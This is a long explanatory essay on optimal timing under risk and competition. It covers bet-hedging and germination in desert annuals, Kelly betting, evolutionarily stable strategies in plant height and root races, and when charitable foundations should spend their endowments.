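In the example so far, a single frost kills every plant, but grazing animals may eat one plant and leave its neighbour. Suppose a lineage has 10,000 plants that all switch on day 90, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of dying on day 80. About 5,000 survive to make 8,103 units each, so the lineage averages close to 4,050 units per plant every year. Because the yield varies so little between years, day 90 is the best switching date here.

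A constant hazard rate therefore didn't call for hedging in the earlier models, which treated each animal's death as separate from the others. What matters is how closely the fates of relatives are tied together. According to Koshkin and colleagues, the type of plant more likely to take over is roughly the one with the larger value of

$$\bar y - \rho\,\frac{\sigma^2}{2\bar y},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average yield, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\rho$ the correlation between the lifetimes of plants of the same type. With no correlation, only the average counts. With perfect correlation, the expression is close to the geometric mean. In their model, a higher correlation makes it best to start reproducing earlier, and mixed growth is best over a wide range in between.

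Plants can also change how correlated their risks are. If a lineage spreads its seeds evenly over ten valleys with independent frosts, all ten have a short season in only one year in 1,024. Dormant seeds similarly spread the risk over years. Koshkin and colleagues note that a disturbance such as fire could raise or lower the correlation, depending on how patchily it kills.

Seed survival can matter as much as the weather. If seed-eating animals take a smaller share of a large crop than of a small one, a plant that doubles its crop more than doubles its surviving offspring. This can cancel the advantage of hedging. Koshkin and colleagues find that when the benefit of extra seed rises steeply enough, the plant should risk a late, abrupt switch from growth to reproduction.

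### Playing safe or spreading the dates

A lineage that faces a shared risk can hedge in two ways. Every plant can follow the same cautious schedule, such as switching to reproduction on day 74, or different offspring can follow different schedules so that some do well whatever happens. *Principles of seed banks* (2020) calls the second strategy diversified bet-hedging and describes a variant, adaptive coin-flipping, in which chance determines what each individual does.

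Whether a shared switching date or a spread of dates is better depends on how much the length of the season varies between years. If frost comes on day 80 or day 100 and each plant can switch only once, no spread of dates beats having every plant switch near day 74. If the early frost comes on day 70 instead, the best shared date is day 64, with a geometric mean of about 885, but a lineage in which 65 percent of the plants switch around day 62 and the rest on day 90 achieves about 1,020. A compromise date does reasonably well in both kinds of year when the two frosts are close together, but it wastes most of the long season when they are far apart, so the lineage then does better if some plants switch late.

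Bacteria are a clear example of diversification. In the 1940s J. W. Bigger treated a culture with penicillin and found that about one cell in a million survived. Levien and colleagues describe later work that traced the histories of such survivors and found that they had entered their resistant state by chance before the antibiotic arrived. These cells slow the population's growth in ordinary times, but they can regrow the population after an attack.

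Some annual plants spread their risk by diversifying within a single individual, so they don't need a mixture of relatives to do it. Sadeh (2008) describes species that produce two types of flower on each plant, one of them underground.

*Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* reports an experiment comparing plant lines whose seeds germinated at nearly the same time with lines whose germination times varied more. Researchers heated the plates to 49°C for half an hour, which kills seedlings but not ungerminated seeds. When the heat came 5 or 8 days after sowing, more of the variable lines' seedlings were alive at the end because some had not yet germinated when the plates were heated. The experiment shows that spreading out germination helps a line survive a catastrophe, but not that catastrophes caused the variation to evolve.

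### Desert annuals

Biologists need many years of field records to test whether bet-hedging in plants evolved in response to risk. Ecologists at the University of Arizona's Desert Laboratory in Tucson have kept such records since 1982. They map individual seedlings after each rain, count the seeds that survivors produce, and sift soil samples for seeds that stayed dormant.

Lawrence Venable used 22 years of these data to compare species. Levien and colleagues report that a smaller share of seeds germinated in species whose success varied more from year to year. Cohen's model predicts this if greater variation means a greater risk of failure.

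Later work tested whether models could predict actual germination fractions. Cohen's original model leaves out competition, as *How seed banks evolve in plants* (2026) points out, but desert seedlings that sprout together compete for water. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, therefore calculated the evolutionarily stable germination fraction for each of 12 species. The observed averages ranged from 9 percent in *Evax multicaulis* to 69 percent in *Erodium texanum*. The correlation between predicted and observed fractions was 0.65, so the predictions accounted for a little over 40 percent of the variation between species.

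Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, modelled how each of 10 species responds to rainfall. Their predictions accounted for 69 percent of the variation in observed germination, measured on a transformed scale. The survival of dormant seeds mattered most, since delaying germination is a better hedge when seeds are more likely to survive in the soil. About 83 percent of dormant *Evax* seeds survive a year, compared with 27 percent in *Monoptilon bellioides*, where about two thirds of seeds germinate each year.

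Both studies usually predicted more germination than the plants show. Gremer and colleagues suggest that thirty years of records may miss rare disasters to which the plants have adapted, or that the plants' physiology limits what can evolve. Either could be right, but rare disasters could explain almost any shortfall in germination, so that explanation needs independent evidence.

The fraction of the plants' seeds that germinate also varies, whereas the simplest model assumes it is fixed. Clauss and Venable used rainfall records to predict the best germination fraction for 12 populations of the desert plantain *Plantago insularis*, and counted seedlings and dormant seeds in four of them for four years.

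| Population, from most to least risky | Predicted share germinating | Observed range | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 10% | 0–97% | 29% |
| Gila Bend | 56% | 6–89% | 48% |
| Organ Pipe | 63% | 53–81% | 68% |
| Florence | 78% | 54–84% | 68% |

The averages broadly follow the prediction, but germination varies widely from year to year. At Sentinel, no seeds germinated in a winter with less than 10 mm of rain, and 97 percent did in a wet El Niño winter. Seeds from drier sites germinated under less demanding conditions than seeds from wetter sites. The low average at dry sites is therefore partly due to the weather, not only to bet-hedging.

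Rain that triggers germination may also help to predict a good season. Gremer and colleagues tested this by simulating competition between plants whose germination fraction varied from year to year, as observed, and plants whose fraction stayed constant. In 9 of the 12 species, a few variable plants could spread through a population of constant ones. An imaginary plant that always germinated in the right years did far better, so the real plants' predictions are poor enough that hedging is still useful. An agent with a similarly unreliable warning could adjust its spending to the warning and still keep some protection in case the warning is wrong.

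### Delayed flowering

Plants that flower once and die face the same problem later in life. Many spend a year or more as a rosette, a low circle of leaves, before they flower. If all of a lineage's rosettes flower in a season that destroys the seed crop, the lineage dies out, but any that wait can flower in a later year. Cohen's germination formula applies if the waiting rosettes survive bad years, with $G$ as the share that flowers and $s$ as the chance that a waiting rosette survives. For example, if half of all years are good, a flowering plant leaves 10 established offspring in a good year, and 90 percent of waiting rosettes survive, about 45 percent of rosettes should flower each year. A rosette that waits also gets larger and may flower more heavily later, so delay can be worthwhile even without any benefit from hedging.

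There is less field evidence here than for germination. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, cite a 2003 study by Simons and Johnston of *Lobelia inflata*, a herb that flowers once, whose flowering times suggest cautious bet-hedging. Tal and Tran also warn that bet-hedging is hard to identify in the wild, because individuals may differ for other reasons. They may carry different genes suited to different conditions, or each may specialise in a different task, even in a stable environment.

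### When an agent should hedge

A foundation that will be dissolved on an unknown date faces a choice like the plant's. Suppose a new law will close it in either year 80 or year 100, and it can turn its wealth into concerts only gradually, as a plant turns leaf into seed. Switching late gives the most concerts on average but a 50 percent chance of none. A plant lineage that keeps taking that chance will almost certainly die out, because all later generations must come from this year's seed. Concerts don't produce more concerts, so the same chance only halves the expected number. Trustees who value each concert equally should therefore switch in year 90.

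The trustees should hedge if the first concerts matter much more to them than later ones. If they value the total in proportion to its logarithm, their problem is the same as the plant lineage's, and the best time for a single switch is near year 74. This is an exception to the earlier conclusion about preserving recordings, which assumed that the trustees could count on reaching the largest total. When the end date is unknown, they may prefer a smaller total that they are more likely to get.

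Shared risk matters to agents too. If trustees care about the total amount of live music in the world, and hundreds of similar foundations face separate dangers, one failure barely changes the total. Each foundation can then aim for the highest average outcome. If one law would close them all, they can't count on others surviving, and trustees who face diminishing returns should spend some of the money early or keep part of it where the law doesn't apply.

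The closest human parallel is a rule for gamblers that John Kelly published in 1956. Levien and colleagues explain it with a bet that doubles the stake with probability $p$ and otherwise loses it. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth but leads almost certainly to ruin. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if the gambler stakes a fraction $2p - 1$ of it each time, which is 20 percent when the chance of winning is 60 percent. After 20 bets at those odds, a gambler who stakes everything has an expected 38 times the initial sum, but only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of having anything left. One who stakes 20 percent each time and wins the expected 12 bets has about 1.5 times the initial sum.

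Kelly's rule applies more to an agent's accumulation than to its final spending, because wealth multiplies when the agent reinvests it. Even while reinvesting, an agent that values every pound equally and cares only about the expected total should stake everything each time. The rule suits agents that want steady growth, but Tal and Tran note that gamblers and investors often stake less than Kelly's fraction because staking the full fraction can bring very large temporary losses.

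Competition can be another reason to follow the rule. Tal and Tran model two lineages in the same changing environment, where a lineage wins if it survives and is larger than the other at the end. If both use the strategy with the highest expected logarithm of growth, neither can improve its chances by switching. This holds for a contest of any length, as long as the risk of extinction is low and the starting sizes include some fair randomness. An agent that values every concert equally might therefore have to grow cautiously if it needs to stay ahead of a rival, although one that has already fallen behind may do better to gamble.

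## Rivals for the same resource

If every tree in a forest were ten metres shorter, the forest would receive the same sunlight, and the trees could put the wood they saved into seeds. But a single tree that stopped growing ten metres early would stand in its neighbours' shade. When plants compete for light, water or soil, the best schedule for one plant depends on what the others do. A schedule can then persist even though every plant would do better if they all changed it.

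Biologists therefore look for an evolutionarily stable strategy. Riechert and Hammerstein (1983), in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*, set out the test that a strategy must pass for no rare alternative to beat it. Let $E(I,J)$ be the payoff to an individual with strategy $I$ when its opponent has strategy $J$. Strategy $I$ is stable if, for every alternative $J$, either

$$E(I,I) > E(J,I),$$

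or

$$E(I,I) = E(J,I) \quad\text{and}\quad E(I,J) > E(J,J).$$

A rare mutant almost always meets $I$, so it usually fails if it does worse against $I$ than $I$ does against itself. If the two do equally well against $I$, then $I$ resists invasion only if the mutant does worse than $I$ against other mutants.

Neither condition requires the population as a whole to do well. In Riechert and Hammerstein's example, desert shrubs can grow shallow side roots or a deep taproot. Suppose that side roots collect 100 units of water, or 50 if the neighbour also has side roots, and that a taproot finds 50 on average whatever the neighbour has. Side roots then do as well as a taproot when the neighbour has side roots, and better when the neighbour has a taproot, so they are the stable strategy. When every shrub has side roots, each gets 50 units. If half the shrubs had taproots, the average would be 62.5,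 or 25 percent more.

### A race for height

The cost of such a race is easy to calculate in a simple example. Each of $n$ plants has the same budget and puts a fraction $h$ of it into height. It receives light in proportion to its share of the total height, and uses the rest of its budget to turn that light into seed. Plant $i$ therefore has the payoff

$$W_i = (1-h_i)\,\frac{h_i}{h_1 + h_2 + \cdots + h_n}.$$

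If all the plants choose the same $h$, each gets a payoff of $(1-h)/n$, so together they do best with as little height as possible. But suppose two plants each put 10 percent into height, which gives each a payoff of 0.45. If one of them puts in 20 percent instead, it gets two thirds of the light and its payoff rises to 0.53, while its neighbour's falls to 0.30.

To find the stable $h$, let the other $n-1$ plants use $h^*$. A small change in one plant's height makes no difference to its payoff when

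$$\frac{1}{h} - \frac{1}{h + (n-1)h^*} = \frac{1}{1-h}.$$

At the stable value $h = h^*$, which gives

$$h^* = \frac{n-1}{2n-1}.$$

| Number of plants | Budget going to height | Total seed, compared with no race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% |
| Very many | Almost 50% | Just over 50% |

When two plants each put one third of their budget into height, each has a payoff of 0.33. If one of them cut that share to 20 percent, or raised it to 50 percent, it would get only 0.30.

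The race for height stops at $h = 1/2$ because growing taller beyond that point reduces seed production by more than the extra light can add. With many neighbours, a plant that grows 1 percent taller gets almost 1 percent more light. At $h = 1/2$, that growth also reduces its seed budget by 1 percent, and at greater heights the reduction is larger.

The limit is higher if tall plants get more than their proportional share of light. If light depends on the square of height, plants in a large group put almost two thirds of their budget into height, and if it depends on the ninth power, almost 90 percent. Still, $h$ never reaches 1, because height spreads only if it leads to more seeds. A plant that put everything into height would leave no offspring even if it took all the light, so any plant that kept back a little for seed would beat it.

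### Competing over a whole season

Plants also compete through the timing of their growth. In 1978 Mirmirani and Oster modelled two annual plants in a differential game, where each player chooses a whole schedule. Each plant's growth depends on both plants' sizes, and at the stable outcome each schedule is the best reply to the other.

*A Generalization of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Dynamic Evolutionary Games among Relatives* (Day and Taylor, 2000) extends this to patches of any number of plants. In its main example, a plant of size $y$ in a patch where the average size is $\bar y$ makes new material at rate $k(y - \alpha\bar y)$, where $k$ is the growth rate from the earlier examples and $\alpha$ is the strength of competition.

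Near the end of the season, every plant is making only seed. At time $t$, an extra gram of body would earn its owner $k(T-t)$ grams of seed. It would also cost the patch $\alpha k(T-t)$ grams by slowing everyone's growth. For selection, this cost matters only to the extent that the plants that bear it share the owner's genes. Let $\bar r$ be the average relatedness of the patch to the owner, counting the owner itself. The plant should switch when the gain minus the weighted cost equals the one gram of seed it could have made instead:

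$$k(T-t_s)(1-\bar r\alpha) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_s = T - \frac{1}{k(1-\bar r\alpha)}.$$

This weighting is a version of Hamilton's rule (W. D. Hamilton, 1964), which weights an effect on a relative by relatedness. Day and Taylor also show that the switch is abrupt and happens only once. The table applies their formula to the hundred-day plant, with $k = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Patch | $\bar r$ | Switch | Seed per plant |
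|---|---|---|---|
| Very many unrelated plants | 0 | Day 90 | 45 |
| Two unrelated plants | 0.5 | Day 87 | 51 |
| Two full siblings | 0.75 | Day 84 | 53 |
| Genetically identical plants | 1 | Day 80 | 55 |

(For two unrelated plants $\bar r$ is 0.5 because each plant makes up half of its own patch.)

In a large patch of unrelated plants, the stable date for switching from growth to reproduction is day 90, the same as for a plant with no neighbours. Neighbours slow a plant's growth in this model, but they don't change how much it gains from one more leaf. The best date for the patch as a whole is day 80, and the plants lose 18 percent of their seed by switching later. They lose far more to slower growth, since a plant without neighbours would make 8,103 units of seed.

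Relatedness has a similar effect on the height race. Weighting the cost to neighbours in the same way gives $h^* = (1-\bar r)/(2-\bar r)$, so two full siblings should put a fifth of their budgets into height instead of a third.

Day and Taylor found that Mirmirani and Oster's general method of including relatives doesn't agree with an explicit genetic model. Mirmirani and Oster's conclusions still hold, because they depend only on the effects of small changes in a schedule, and the two approaches agree on those.

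Plants in both models also follow schedules fixed in advance, so they can't respond when a neighbour starts to flower. People and companies can react to each other. Riechert and Hammerstein note that rivals who meet repeatedly, without knowing which meeting will be the last, may do best to cooperate. Agents that can hold each other to an agreement could therefore waste less than these models predict.

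### Reasons to switch later

A plant has a stronger reason to keep growing if its growth depends on being larger than its neighbours. Silva, Hansson and Johansson (2024), in *Phenological evolution in annual plants under light competition*, model this by adding a bonus to the growth rate of a plant that is larger than average and a penalty for one that is smaller. If $c$ is the strength of this effect and $x_1(t_s)$ is the plant's size when it switches, the stable date is

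$$t_s = T - \frac{1}{k + c\,x_1(t_s)}.$$

Cohen's formula has only $k$ in the denominator. The extra term in the denominator here represents the advantage of outgrowing the neighbours, and it always delays the switch. With Silva and colleagues' standard values, scaled to a hundred-day season, the stable switching date moves from day 67 to about day 84. But because every plant delays, none outgrows its neighbours, and each makes about 18 percent less seed than if they had all switched on day 67.

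The race can also cancel part of the gain from better growing conditions. If $k$ rises by a sixth in this example, plants that keep their old switch date make about 77 percent more seed than before. Once they evolve to the new, later stable date, they make only about 43 percent more. Silva and colleagues find a similar loss when the season gets longer.

Losses of plant material partly counteract the delay. If leaves and seeds decay at the same rate, decay shouldn't change when a plant without competitors switches from growth to reproduction. The same holds for workers and sexuals in an insect colony. A competing plant should switch earlier than it would without decay, because decay also reduces the size advantage it could gain by growing longer.

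Growth that captures space can similarly be worth more than its direct yield. A plant that spreads over bare ground gets the light and water there and keeps them from its neighbours. It can therefore benefit from continuing to spread while bare ground remains and it can hold what it has taken.

### Reasons to switch earlier

Rivals can also make the switch come earlier by using up a resource they all need. Suppose the soil holds enough water after winter rain for 1,000 units of new material per plant. Growth is exponential with $k = 0.1$, the frost comes on day 100, and no water evaporates.

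| Water supply | Switch | Water runs out | Final body | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Day 90 | Never | 8,103 | 8,103 |
| A fixed supply for each plant | Day 51 | Day 100 | 171 | 830 |
| The same supply per plant, shared by many | Day 62 | Day 72 | 500 | 500 |

A plant with its own soil can build a small body and make its water last until the frost. In shared soil, any water it saves goes to its neighbours. Each plant can barely change the day the water runs out, so it does best to switch from growth to seed ten days before that day, just as the best switch was ten days before the frost in the original example. Plants in shared soil use half their water to build bodies and make 40 percent less seed than plants with their own soil.

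The shortage moves the switch from day 90 to day 62. A plant with its own supply would do best to switch on day 51, so sharing delays the switch. Whether competition hastens or delays the switch therefore depends on whether the comparison is with no shortage or with an unshared supply.

Places for seedlings can run out in the same way. If there are 1,000 places per plant and the first seeds to arrive take them, the stable switch is on day 69 and the places are full by day 79. A plant that waited until day 90 would have nowhere to put its seeds. If the places instead fill gradually, and a seed's chance of finding one falls by 5 percent a day, the effect is the same as that of a 5 percent hazard rate, and the switch moves from day 90 to day 86.

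Competition among siblings can also hasten the switch, because it slows growth as self-shading does, according to Lindh and colleagues.

### Crowded seedlings and uncertain seasons

The annual-plant model by Koshkin and colleagues includes competition between seedlings. If seedlings compete for a limited number of sites, a plant that produces twice as many seeds has fewer than twice as many surviving offspring. In a season of known length, this doesn't change the best switch date, because the schedule that produces the most seeds still leaves the most survivors.

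It does matter when the length of the season varies. A huge crop in a long year is then worth less, compared with a modest crop in a short one, than the number of seeds would suggest. Koshkin and colleagues represent the value of a crop of size $y$ by $y^a/a$. With $a = 1$, every extra seed counts equally. The smaller $a$ is, the faster the value of extra seeds falls, and strong crowding can make $a$ negative. (As $a$ approaches zero, the best schedule is the one that maximises the geometric mean.)

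In one example, the frost is equally likely to come at any time between day 40 and day 120, and growth slows as the plant gets larger.

| Value of $a$ | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | One abrupt, late switch |
| Between about −3.5 and 1 | A period of mixed growth and reproduction before the final switch to seed |
| Below about −3.5 | One abrupt, early switch |

An abrupt switch could therefore indicate very severe crowding or none at all, and its date would help to distinguish them. Crowding also narrows the range of conditions in which a mixture is best. In the earlier example, where $a$ was 0, a spread of about 34 days in the frost date was enough to guarantee a mixture, but at $a = -2$ the spread must be about 58 days.

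The model counts a plant's total seed crop but not when each seed arrives, so it accounts for crowding among seedlings but not for the advantage early seeds gain by taking the available sites.

### Soybeans that share soil

*Competitive games among plants*, from the University of Texas at Austin, gives tall trunks and fine roots as examples of "competitive overinvestments", which help an individual compete but can make the group less productive. Researchers can test this more easily with roots in pots than with tree height in a forest.

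In 2001 Gersani, Brown and colleagues grew soybeans in a glasshouse, either alone or in pairs that shared twice the space and nutrients, so each plant had the same resources on average. According to *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, plants that shared grew 85 percent more root mass than plants with their own soil. Plants with their own soil produced 30 percent more seed by dry weight and averaged 8.70 pods, compared with 7.66 for plants that shared.

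O'Brien (2009) put the usual loss at 20 to 30 percent for crops such as soybeans and peas. O'Brien also co-wrote the soybean study, so this estimate isn't independent support.

Critics of such experiments object that they don't control for soil volume. The shared pots held the same amount of soil per plant as the pots with one plant, but each plant's roots could spread through twice as much. Plants often grow more roots in larger pots even without neighbours, so the extra root mass might be a response to space rather than competition. Giving the lone plant a pot as large as the shared one would double its nutrients unless the researchers diluted them. A simple comparison of one plant with two can't keep the soil volume, total nutrients and nutrient concentration all equal for each plant.

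The lower seed yield is harder to explain by space alone, but it doesn't show that plants detect competitors and adjust their roots in response. A plant that grows roots to fill whatever soil it can reach might grow more of them than is useful in a shared pot, even if it isn't responding to its neighbour.

Partitions can help separate these explanations. A solid plastic sheet gives each plant its own soil, while a mesh can let water and nutrients pass but keep the roots apart, so each plant has the same root space as with the sheet. *Does a tragedy of the commons due to individual competition* describes an experiment of this kind with two wheat varieties from Gansu, China. The modern variety has smaller roots and a higher grain yield than the older one. Breeders may have removed some wasteful competition by selecting for the yield of whole fields, although they could have changed many other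 traits too.

Other species have responded to neighbours by growing more roots, fewer roots or the same amount. The soybean result shows that sharing soil can harm plants, but 85 percent is not a reliable estimate of how much competition increases root growth in plants generally.

The prediction that relatives compete less is also difficult to test. In *Kin Selection in Plants*, Torices, Gardner and colleagues discuss the possibility that selection favours restraint among related plants. But Simonsen, Chow and Stinchcombe (2014) grew an annual legume in groups of relatives and non-relatives, and they propose a statistical explanation in *Reduced plant competition among kin can be explained by Jensen's inequality*. If each increase in a plant's size adds less seed than the last, a group of similar plants makes more seed than a varied group with the same average size. For example, if seed output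 is the square root of size, two plants of size 5 make 2.24 units each, while plants of sizes 1 and 9 average 2. Relatives may be more alike in size, so they could make more seed together without any restraint.

### Foundations that compete for donors

Suppose ten foundations compete for the same donors. Each divides its staff's time between fundraising and concerts, and receives donations in proportion to its share of the total fundraising. If the number of concerts it puts on is proportional to its donations multiplied by the staff time left for concerts, the model is the same as the one for the height race. Each foundation should spend 47 percent of its staff's time on fundraising, and together they put on just over half as many concerts as they could.

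This assumes that the trustees value only their own concerts. If they value all live music equally, whoever pays for it, then like genetically identical plants they have no reason to race. If they value only their own, they should still not put everything into fundraising, because concerts also need staff time. A rival that valued size for its own sake would not have this reason to stop.

The foundations also have to choose between concerts and fundraising in the same period. The limit of one half would not apply if they could save everything and hold their concerts after the competition ended.

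## Growth that never slows: when waiting always looks better

A foundation that saved everything until its rivals stopped competing would still have to choose a date to spend. Suppose it has no rivals left and no closing date, and its trustees value every concert equally, whenever it takes place. As in the earlier example, its endowment grows by 5 percent a year, with a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything. If it starts with £1 million and the trustees plan to spend it all after $t$ years, their expected spending in millions of pounds is

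$$V(t) = e^{(0.05-0.02)t}.$$

| Planned date | Endowment if it survives | Chance that it survives | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £1 million | 100% | £1 million |
| Year 50 | £12 million | 37% | £4.5 million |
| Year 100 | £148 million | 14% | £20 million |
| Year 200 | £22 billion | 1.8% | £403 million |
| Never | | | Nothing |

Whatever date the trustees choose, waiting another year would raise expected spending by about 3 percent, so no date is best. But if they always wait another year, they never pay for a concert, which is worse than spending on any date.

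Dorf on Law's *When Does Charity Do the Most Good?* (2016) describes a donor with $100 million, enough to pay for a year's treatment for a million patients. If the money earns 3 percent a year after inflation, waiting one year would help 30,000 more people, and waiting a little less than fifty years would help four million in all.

### The wine and the trust

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the philosopher John Pollock's 1983 description of the problem, which uses a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but this wine improves forever. If its owner is immortal, the wine will always be better tomorrow, and an owner who keeps waiting for that reason will never drink it.

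*When to terminate a charitable trust?* (Landesman, 1995) replaces the wine with a trust whose money compounds while people remain in need. However late the trust closes, closing later would have helped more people. The article ends with a century-long trust that Landesman and some peers set up. *Landesman Reviews Vallentyne* adds that the problem doesn't require an infinite amount of good. The trust helps a finite number of people whenever it closes, but no closing date maximizes that number.

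*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes infinite sequences in which each choice looks better than the one before, but which converge to a choice far worse than the others would suggest. The foundation faces such a sequence. Its expected spending rises with each later date it considers, but the dates converge to never spending, which makes its expected spending zero.

### Settling for enough

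The trustees could stop looking for the best date and accept one that is good enough, which philosophers call satisficing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that can take one unit of value now or postpone, then take two units or postpone again, and so on. If the agent must choose the best option, or even nearly the best, it has to postpone every time. An agent with a fixed standard, such as a hundred units, would take the value once that amount was available.

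This solution is weak because its standard is arbitrary. If a thousand concerts are enough, trustees who can afford that many could still have 1,030 by waiting a year, and their values give them no reason to refuse. Settling for nearly the best works better when there is a ceiling. If the wine's quality rises towards 100 points but never reaches it, the owner can drink it at 99 and lose less than one point. The number of concerts has no ceiling, so whenever the trustees spend, they could have funded any multiple of that number by waiting long enough.

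### Binding oneself to a date

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) treats Landesman's trust as a realistic version of Pollock's wine. It also introduces a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but if she eats infinitely many slices she must leave the Garden of Eden. No single slice can make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she seems to have good reason to eat each one. But if she follows this reasoning for every slice, she loses the Garden.

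Eve would avoid this if she could bind herself beforehand to stop after, say, a million slices. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* and argues that it would have surprising implications for other debates in decision theory.

Whichever view is right, trustees often can bind themselves by writing a closing date into the foundation's charter. Only 8 to 10 percent of foundations choose a limited life, according to a study from the Aspen Institute. A binding date guarantees that the money gets spent, but the trustees still can't pick a best date, because spending in year 301 would be better than spending in year 300.

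A binding commitment can matter even when there is a best date to spend. *The Philanthropist’s Paradox* considers a donor who cares only about people who are alive at the time of the decision. Suppose that money doubles every 50 years, that 1 percent of the original people die each year, and that newborns replace them. If the donor's spending helps everyone alive equally, it does the most for the original people after about 28 years. But by then the donor also cares about everyone born since, so the best date is another 28 years away. A donor who recalculates each time will never give unless bound by a commitment made at the start, and even then will want to wait longer when the date arrives.

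### Ramsey's rule: spending a share each year

The trustees so far spend everything at once. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, published a model of saving in which an agent can spend some of its stock every year. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* applies it to donors. Let the stock grow at a constant rate $g$, and let $\rho$ be pure impatience, the rate at which the agent cares less about a benefit simply because it comes later. The agent chooses its yearly spending $c$ to maximise

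$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,\frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\,dt.$$

(When $\eta = 1$, the logarithm of $c$ replaces the fraction.) As with reproduction, $\eta$ measures how fast returns diminish.

The equation for gradual reproduction also applies here, with $g$ in place of the growth from an extra gram of body and $\rho$ in place of the biological discount rate. On the best schedule, spending grows at the rate $(g-\rho)/\eta$. If the agent spends a constant share $s$ of its stock each year, the stock and the spending both grow at $g-s$. Setting these two rates equal gives

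$$s = g - \frac{g-\rho}{\eta} = \frac{(\eta-1)g+\rho}{\eta}.$$

The table uses a growth rate of 5 percent.

| $\eta$ | Value of the next pound after yearly spending doubles | Best share with no impatience | Best share with 1% impatience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of what it was | None exists | None exists |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 4 | 6% | 3.75% | 4% |

$\eta$ has a large effect on how much a perfectly patient agent should save. A pound saved at 5 percent a year becomes two pounds in about 14 years. If $\eta$ is 2 and yearly spending has also doubled by then, each of those pounds is worth only a quarter as much, so saving has lost half the original pound's value. The agent's spending should therefore grow more slowly than 5 percent a year. The best rate is 2.5 percent, which leaves the other 2.5 percent of the stock to spend each year.

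If $\eta$ is 1, the two pounds are each worth half as much, and the agent breaks even only if its spending grows as fast as its money can, which is possible only if it never takes anything out. If $\eta$ is 0.5, spending would have to grow by 10 percent a year, faster than the money grows, so no spending schedule lets the agent break even.

The zero in the table reflects the same problem as the wine, except that the agent chooses what share to spend instead of when to spend. Suppose one perfectly patient agent with $\eta = 1$ spends 1 percent of its stock each year, and another spends half a percent. The second spends less for the first 139 years and more in every year after that. An even smaller share would eventually allow even more spending, but an agent that chose a share of zero would never spend anything.

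Whether a patient agent ever spends therefore depends on what it wants. Trustees who want to keep an orchestra playing should start spending now, while those who want to preserve old recordings are back to choosing a single date. If there are only 10,000 recordings, the trustees can stop saving as soon as they can afford to preserve them all. *The Philanthropist's Paradox* similarly suggests that donors could stop saving once they have enough to solve all the world's problems. This fails if the cost of solving them grows faster than the donors' money.

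A donor may agree with Ramsey that pure impatience is "ethically indefensible" and still discount the future, because it could lose everything before it spends. A hazard rate $\mu$ of total loss adds to impatience in the formula, so $\rho+\mu$ replaces $\rho$. (This doesn't count the empty years after a loss as a further harm.) A patient agent ($\rho=0$) with a hazard rate of half a percent a year should spend half a percent of its stock each year if $\eta$ is 1, and 2.75 percent if $\eta$ is 2.

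### How slowing growth restores a date

No stock can grow at a constant rate forever, if only because of physical limits. Suppose the foundation's return starts at $g_0$ and decays exponentially with a time constant $\tau_0$, so that after $\tau_0$ years it has fallen to about 37 percent of its starting value. By the general stopping rule, trustees who value every pound equally should wait until the return has fallen to the hazard rate. Tannira and Bettencourt give the date:

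$$t^* = \tau_0\,\ln\!\left(\frac{g_0}{\mu}\right).$$

With a starting return of 5 percent, a time constant of 100 years and a hazard rate of 1 percent, this is $100 \times \ln 5$, or about 161 years.

| Hazard rate | Best date | Endowment by then, if it survives | Chance that it survives | Expected multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Year 391 | 134 times the start | 68% | 91 |
| 0.5% | Year 230 | 90 times | 32% | 28 |
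| 1% | Year 161 | 55 times | 20% | 11 |
| 2% | Year 92 | 20 times | 16% | 3.2 |
| 5% | Now | The starting sum | 100% | 1 |

With no hazard, the endowment's growth would slow as it approached 148 times its starting size, but it would never reach that limit, so there would again be no best date. If what the agent can achieve has a ceiling, any constant hazard rate, however small, produces a best date, because the reward for waiting is limited while the chance of surviving to collect it keeps falling towards zero.

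Having a date for spending matters more than the exact date. At a hazard rate of 1 percent, trustees who spend in year 100 instead of year 161 lose only about a fifth of the expected total.

Fluctuating returns also make the best date earlier for a risk-averse agent. Tannira and Bettencourt show that volatility $\sigma$ has the same effect as raising the discount rate by $\eta\sigma^2/2$. If $\sigma$ is 14 percent a year and $\eta$ is 1, this adds about one percentage point, and the best date in the example moves from year 161 to about year 93.

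Uncertainty about the hazard rate has the opposite effect. Suppose an endowment grows steadily by 5 percent a year, and its hazard rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. Waiting one year slightly lowers the expected total, because the average hazard rate of 5.5 percent exceeds the growth rate, but waiting a century multiplies it by 27. An endowment that survives a century almost certainly has the lower hazard rate, so the discount rate falls over time. Tannira and Bettencourt derive this fall for a range of possible hazards. Trustees who care only about the expected total would then again have no best date to spend.

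### Investing to give later

*Pay It Forward?* (Galle, 2016) reports that American foundations and similar institutions hold about $1 trillion and spend a tiny fraction of it each year. Some economists think many donors should wait even longer. *Efficient Charity Donation* summarises a talk in which Robin Hanson argued that real returns on investment have exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years. On this view, the benefits of a gift made today grow only as fast as the economy, while invested money grows faster.

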